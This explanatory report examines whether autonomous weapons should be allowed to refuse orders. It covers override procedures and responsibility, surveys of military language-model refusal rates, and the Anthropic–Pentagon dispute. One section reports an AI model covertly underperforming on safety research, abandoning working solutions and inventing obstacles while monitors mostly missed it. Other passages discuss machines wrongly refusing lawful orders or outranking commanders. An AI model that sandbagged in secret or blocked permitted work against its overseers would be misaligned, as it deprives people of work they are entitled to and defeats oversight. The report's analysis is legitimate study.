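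### Whether software can apply the law

Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following legal rules is much more demanding than it looks. Schieman identifies three difficulties: the variety of rules, changes in what their words mean, and the need for "global reasoning", in which almost any fact may turn out to be relevant.

The example munition could encounter all three. Applying a ban on attacking hospitals takes a different kind of reasoning from weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The word "hospital" might cover a tent with two beds but not an abandoned clinic that soldiers use as a barracks. A wedding invitation found on the other side of the country might explain why 40 people have gathered beside the radar.

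Commanders may only need machines that behave lawfully, whether or not the machines reason about the law. Software might learn from thousands of examples to avoid unlawful attacks, much as it learns to recognise a vehicle. Schieman accepts that such machines could leave everyone better off than human soldiers do, but has philosophical doubts about the approach. In practice, a commander also has little to check if a machine cannot identify the rule behind its refusal.

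Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics of these weapons idealise the human soldier. A fair comparison has to include soldiers who feel no compassion and deliberately kill civilians. For decisions about whether a machine may refuse orders, the relevant comparison is between a fallible commander working alone and the same commander checked by a fallible machine.

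That comparison favours refusal more than it favours autonomous attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers critics who believe that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. If the critics are right, nobody should let a machine choose targets. But a machine that can only veto attacks, like the MinAI design, could still stop some unlawful ones even if it recognised only some civilians. A false refusal can be deadly, though, for example if a ship's defensive gun refuses to fire at an incoming missile.

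### Weapons that outrank commanders

If a commander cannot overrule a machine's refusal, the machine in effect outranks the commander. Grimal and Pollard conclude that a machine should sometimes be able to override the chain of command, and they ask whether a fighter jet should have a higher rank than its pilot. They also imagine a machine that acts as a military police officer, with rules for using force when it arrests soldiers on its own side.

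Machines that can refuse orders could also make people less free to refuse them. Grimal and Pollard ask whether a pilot should face a court martial for ignoring a machine's recommendation to fire, and note that some countries may want machines to ensure that soldiers carry out orders. A force that trusted a machine's legal judgement enough to let it refuse might also treat its approval as grounds for overruling any soldier who objected. The operator would then find it harder to disobey an order that the machine had wrongly approved.

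In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that forces should operate these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". This nonbinding principle fits poorly with a machine that nobody can overrule. *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives militaries a choice between showing that ethical weapons are possible without refusal and developing a safe right to refuse that keeps humans in the loop.

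Supporters can reply that an override solves much of the problem. After a passive refusal, the commander remains in charge and only has to repeat the order, with the refusal on record. But the override weakens the protection against a determined criminal, who would use it. Giving the override decision to a different officer would help, because two people would have to agree to the attack. This takes time, so it is better suited to a munition that can circle while it waits than to a gun defending a ship.

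### Refusing to fire and acting against an order

A machine that refuses to fire leaves an attack undone, while one that acts against an order does something else that its commander has not approved, such as attacking a different target, disabling another weapon or arresting the commander. The table compares how far the arguments apply to each case.

| Argument | Refusing to fire | Acting against an order |
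|---|---|---|
| Refusal would prevent unlawful attacks | Supports it, if false refusals are not too costly | Gives little support, because a mistaken action could itself be an unlawful attack |
| Soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders | Offers a model | Gives no support, because the duty is only to not carry out the order |
| Machines could deny a dictator the use of force | Supports it, if the dictator cannot change the software | Gives weak support, because the machine would have to choose a side and fight for it |
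| Soldiers should be free to hold fire | Gives partial support, since programmers decide the restraint in advance | Gives no support |
| Prevention is not compliance | Counts against it, especially if nobody can override the refusal | Counts against it more strongly |
| Software cannot apply the law reliably | Counts against it less, because a person has also judged the attack | Counts against it fully, because the machine acts on its own judgement |
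| Machines should not outrank commanders | Counts against refusals that nobody can override | Counts against it fully |

Most arguments for refusal authority support only refusing to fire. International humanitarian law permits attacks but does not require them, so a munition that declines to strike a radar does not breach the rules on targeting. If it instead attacked the commander's headquarters to prevent another strike, it would be making a new decision to kill, with all the legal and technical doubts that involves.

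A munition already in flight complicates the distinction, because it has to turn away to avoid striking. Designers can limit this by allowing only the fallback actions that the commander approved before launch. After refusing an order, the munition may fly to the approved disposal area, but it may not choose another target or decide where to come down.

A machine should also have no authority to refuse orders to stop. An operator who sees a family that the camera has missed must be able to call off the strike, even if the software has found the attack lawful. None of the arguments for refusal supports letting the munition continue. Letting a machine reject an abort order would remove an existing safeguard, and a ruler or intruder who altered the machine's rules could leave nobody able to stop it.

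## What happens when a machine declines a lawful order

A force that gives its weapons refusal authority has to plan for wrong refusals. Suppose the example munition has this authority, and 15 minutes into the mission the commander orders it to strike the radar. Transport aircraft will come within the radar's range ten minutes later. Two people are standing beside the radar, and the operator can see from their uniforms that they are its crew, so the order is lawful. But the manufacturer has built in a rule against striking near anyone the software cannot identify as a soldier, and that rule overrides the commander's order. The software cannot identify the two people as soldiers, so the munition rejects the order and keeps circling.

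### The report and the time to judge it

At first the operator sees only that the munition has not dived. It may have refused the order, failed to receive it, or jammed a fin. The munition's report should therefore begin by confirming that it received, authenticated and rejected the order. The report should then identify the rule that led to the refusal, attach the images used in the decision, and state what the munition will do next and how long it can wait.

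The operator needs the images because the software may have detected someone she has missed. If they show only the two crew members, the refusal is a mistake. If they show a third person lying under a tree, the order may still be lawful, but the commander has to reconsider it.

The table gives invented times for checking the refusal and then overriding it.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Report and images reach the operator | 1 second |
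| Operator compares the images with the video | 45 seconds |
| Commander decides | 60 seconds |
| Second officer checks and confirms | 90 seconds |
| Command reaches the munition | 1 second |
| Munition completes its circuit and dives | Up to 68 seconds |

The total is 4 minutes 25 seconds, so the munition could still destroy the radar more than five minutes before the aircraft arrive. If it refused later than 20 minutes 35 seconds into the mission, an override might come too late.

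Some weapons leave no time for an operator to review a refusal. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship about 33 seconds after the ship detects it 10 km away, which is less time than the operator needs to compare the images. A defensive gun should probably either have no authority to refuse or allow one person to override its refusal immediately.

### Accept, repeat, override or use another weapon

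The commander can accept the refusal even if it is mistaken. Accepting it may be the best choice if the aircraft can wait or take another route with little effect on the mission.

Repeating the order makes sense when something has changed, such as when the two people have walked away or the operator has marked them as soldiers. Of the three kinds of refusal that Grimal and Pollard describe, only a preventative one would block such a repeat. Repeating the order with no new information is more dangerous. If the software has an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting the order each time, five attempts give a 41 per cent chance of an attack (1 − 0.9⁵). The crew would then have overridden the refusal without anyone's approval. The munition should count repeated orders and report them to the second officer.

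An override sets the refusal aside, and needs a procedure of its own.

Finally, the commander can use another weapon. Suppose a rocket takes three minutes from request to impact. If the munition refuses at 19 minutes and the commander requests the rocket only after the second officer's check, the rocket arrives 16 seconds after the aircraft come into range. The commander should therefore alert the rocket crew as soon as the munition refuses. But a rocket has no camera, so if the munition correctly detected a civilian, the rocket would kill the same person. Whoever approves the rocket strike should receive the munition's report, or commanders could easily bypass the override procedure by changing weapons.

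Whatever the commander chooses, the force should keep a record of the order, the images, the software version, the rule behind the refusal, each person's decision and the times. The munition has to send its part before it dives, because the strike destroys the data on board. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require a database of failures and near misses, but it is unclear whether a refusal would count as either.

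### Arkin's responsibility advisor

The most detailed public design for an override comes from Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. Their responsibility advisor works alongside the ethical governor, the software that checks each lethal action a robot proposes. It is meant to make clear who is responsible for what the robot does, starting before the mission:

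1. The operator logs in, and the advisor checks their authority and the date of their training.
2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has already screened.
3. The advisor displays each obligation to use force, one at a time, and the operator accepts it.
4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
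5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

If the governor later blocks an attack, the operator can ask to override it. The advisor lists each rule the attack would break, explains why, and can show the relevant law. The operator has to tick off each rule. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then send separate coded messages in the correct order. The system logs the override and notifies higher authorities, military lawyers and international authorities. Few governments would agree to notify an outside body during a war, but notifying a military lawyer seems practical.

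Stopping an attack is much easier. One operator can do it instantly, without reading an explanation first.

The published logic has a weakness, because an override simply reverses the governor's decision. If the governor forbids a shot, an override allows it, and if the governor allows a shot, an override forbids it. Suppose the operator sees a child and overrides a permitted shot, and a moment later the governor also detects the child and withdraws permission. If the override is still active, the two decisions cancel out and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule might prevent this, depending on how engineers apply it. Separate commands for stopping and firing would be safer:

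Fire only if (the check permits it or two people override the check) and nobody has ordered a stop

Arkin and colleagues discuss overrides mainly as exceptions to the law of war that a human might make when facing an "imminent catastrophe", the philosopher Michael Walzer's phrase. They generally advise against such overrides and suggest that designers might be wise to omit them, so that the system can err only by not firing. That is sensible when the governor has applied a legal prohibition correctly, but less so when the software has mistaken soldiers for civilians, an error that two people should be able to correct.

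The team had built only part of the advisor. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user preparing two missions. One recreated a gathering of enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the other recreated a helicopter attack in which the pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions for both missions. The test covered the steps before a mission and did not measure whether the advisor changed anyone's decisions or how people used overrides.

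### When crews learn to dismiss warnings

An override can rescue a lawful attack, but it also lets a crew attack when the refusal was correct. The detector in the earlier example raised 68 alarms in 1,000 attacks, of which 49 were false, and a wrongful attack counted as 99 times worse than a false abort. Suppose refusals follow the same pattern, and crews override 80 per cent of the false ones. If b is the share of correct refusals that they also override, the override does more good than harm only if:

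0.8 × 49 > 99 × 19 × b, so b < 0.021

Crews would have to respect all but about one in 48 of the correct refusals, but experience would lead them to override more. With these figures, about one crew in five would see five false refusals before its first correct one (0.72⁵ ≈ 0.19) and could reasonably start to expect the next to be false too.

Tick boxes are weak protection against this habit because a crew that has ticked the same box many times may stop reading it. Requiring the operator to mark and identify each person in the image would be better. The second officer should study the images before hearing the operator's opinion. If each of them would wrongly dismiss 10 per cent of correct refusals, and they judge independently, both would dismiss the same correct refusal only 1 per cent of the time. If the second officer always agrees with the operator, the figure stays at 10 per cent,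 well above the limit.

A force can measure how often crews wrongly override correct refusals by including such refusals in exercises. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than 2 per cent, it would need 149 independent exercises with no wrongful overrides. Reducing false refusals would help more than any screen design, because crews would have less reason to distrust the software.

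### Who answers for the result

A false refusal that lets the radar survive does not break international humanitarian law, so responsibility for the failed mission falls under military discipline and contracts. A crew that followed the procedure should not be at fault. The commander may be at fault if the munition was known to refuse too often for such an urgent target. The officials who approved the built-in rule may be at fault if it was too strict, and the manufacturer may be if the software did not meet its specification. Arkin and colleagues likewise assign responsibility to the people who write a robot's rules and those who translate them into machine-readable form.

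Harm to friendly troops is more serious. Suppose the radar guides a missile that brings down one of the transport aircraft. A soldier who had refused the lawful order might face a court martial, but an inquiry into the munition's refusal could examine only people's decisions. It should ask whether the commander had a second weapon ready, whether the override depended on an officer nobody could reach, and whether those who granted refusal authority knew the risk to troops. Compensation for the families would depend on national law. A commander should not rely on a single weapon that can refuse when lives depend on the strike.

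In the design by Arkin and colleagues, a robot that has been overridden is treated as an extension of the soldier, and the people who override it accept all responsibility for its actions. This is too simple, because engineers should share the blame if, for example, the camera had frozen and they had failed to make the system show that the images were 20 seconds old. Criminal liability also depends on what the people involved knew and intended, so it cannot be decided by whose name was typed to authorize the override. A recorded refusal would make it harder for a commander to deny knowing about civilians, but it would be weaker evidence if most of the system's warnings were false.

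Public doctrine has little on machines that decline lawful orders. The Sanremo handbook has no rules for autonomous systems. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to end engagements at their limits, but its 2023 text has no procedure for a weapon that rejects an order. Neither document sets a time for judging a refusal, names who may override it, or assigns responsibility for troops left unprotected. The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes commanders accountable for several obligations on the use of AI, but these concern free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Forces may have classified procedures, or they may have written none because refusal authority is still mostly a proposal.

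### Open refusal and silent underperformance

All these procedures depend on the machine reporting its refusal, but a machine could instead accept an order and carry it out badly. OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), describes similar behavior outside weapons systems. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when it helped with some AI safety research.

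OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when OpenAI framed it as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts and found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap.

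OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which is less surprising given how many results an observer would need to detect it. A tester would need about 490 independent items of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 16 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A single open refusal, by contrast, is visible at once. OpenAI also says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

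If a future munition accepted the order and then steered wide of the radar, the crew would probably record a miss or a faulty fin. Nobody would review the rule that made it steer away, correct the mistake about the two soldiers or warn the aircraft in time. Engineers might spend weeks replacing parts that worked. A force that wants its weapons to have refusal authority should require them to refuse openly. It should also test for silent failures by comparing a weapon's performance on matched orders that differ only in whether its rules call for refusal. This concern applies mainly to future weapons built on more general models.

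### How often language models decline military requests

Armed forces already use language models, the general-purpose software behind chatbots, and these models decline some requests. When they do, an analyst or planner usually receives no answer. This is less dangerous than a weapon failing to fire, but it can still cause delays.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest rate of outright refusal among the models was 98.2 per cent. The study counted evasive answers separately, and their rate ranged from 0 to 21.3 per cent.

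*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found much lower refusal rates for some models on questions about military doctrine. It counted a false refusal whenever a model declined to choose an answer to a valid question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never declined, while DeepSeek R1 declined questions in nine areas of doctrine. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B declined some questions on weapons control status, the instruction that tells air-defence crews when they may fire. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger these refusals even though the question supplied the rules of engagement. All these models are old by late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models decline.

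The two studies asked different questions, so their refusal rates are not directly comparable. Both measured refusals of requests that the researchers considered legitimate, so a model that helped with everything, including a plan to attack a village, would get a perfect score. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals* argues that closed military models should reach zero refusals. Such a model would suit an analyst who needs a quick answer about an enemy weapon, but it would leave people and other software to catch every unlawful request. A better test would also include requests that a model should decline, and report both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance.

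### Refusals, contract terms and off switches

Three separate things can limit the military use of an AI model, though people often describe any limit that an AI company places on that use as a "veto". The table applies all three to Anthropic's Claude models, using facts from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Limit | How it works | What the court found about Claude |
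|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | Training leads the model to decline some requests | In 2025 a commercial version declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| The supplier's contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | The Pentagon's terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could not enforce them technologically |
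| The supplier's power to switch the model off | The supplier keeps access to the running system | Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was deployed on Pentagon systems |

Model refusals and contract restrictions have different remedies. When a health agency reported that Anthropic's model was refusing requests, Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. A customer who dislikes a contract term can negotiate or choose another supplier. Only an off switch could stop a system in the middle of an operation.

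The court found that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. A supplier without access to the current model can therefore still shape the next one. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before approving it for operational use, which should reveal some changes but may miss a rare one.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

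In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an email on 15 January 2026 that the company's proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

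Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either exclude it as a risk to the supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

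Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement, he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

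Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during operations, and said the company had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its restrictions. If so, the arrangement would have been a poor fit for urgent operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policies.

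The memo also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Before the exclusion, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Two courts have ruled on the exclusion, under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The order still leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

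On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, and that its definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic told the court it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, wrote that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

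The majority's point about updates is correct, but it applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in refusing to accept a contract term. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but the judges disagree about whether it also justifies labelling a company a security risk.

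Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the petition (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision appears to be public as of early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 law still stands.

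The status of Anthropic's contracts is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the Pentagon cancelled them after the March notice. But according to the August order, the government argued that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, when an injunction was blocking part of the exclusion.

### The memorandum's clause on suppliers

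The White House memorandum turned the Pentagon's concern into general policy in June. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on for their missions, and that no company can "materially modify" one "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

It is unclear whether approval could also allow a power to disable a system. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval, which suggests that approval could allow it.

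The clause clearly covers a secret off switch, but its effect on contract terms is less certain. A promise not to use a model for autonomous killing gives the supplier a legal claim if the customer breaks it, but no technical means of stopping the model. An official could still argue that a supplier with the right to end the contract has the capability to "prevent use". Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them.

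The clause does not clearly forbid a model or weapon from refusing orders. If the Pentagon had examined and approved the munition's built-in rule before delivery, and the manufacturer could neither change nor trigger it afterwards, the power to refuse would come from the government. A hidden rule would be much harder to defend, because the commander would learn of it only when the munition failed to dive. The awaited update to the Pentagon's directive could settle whether forces may grant refusal authority.
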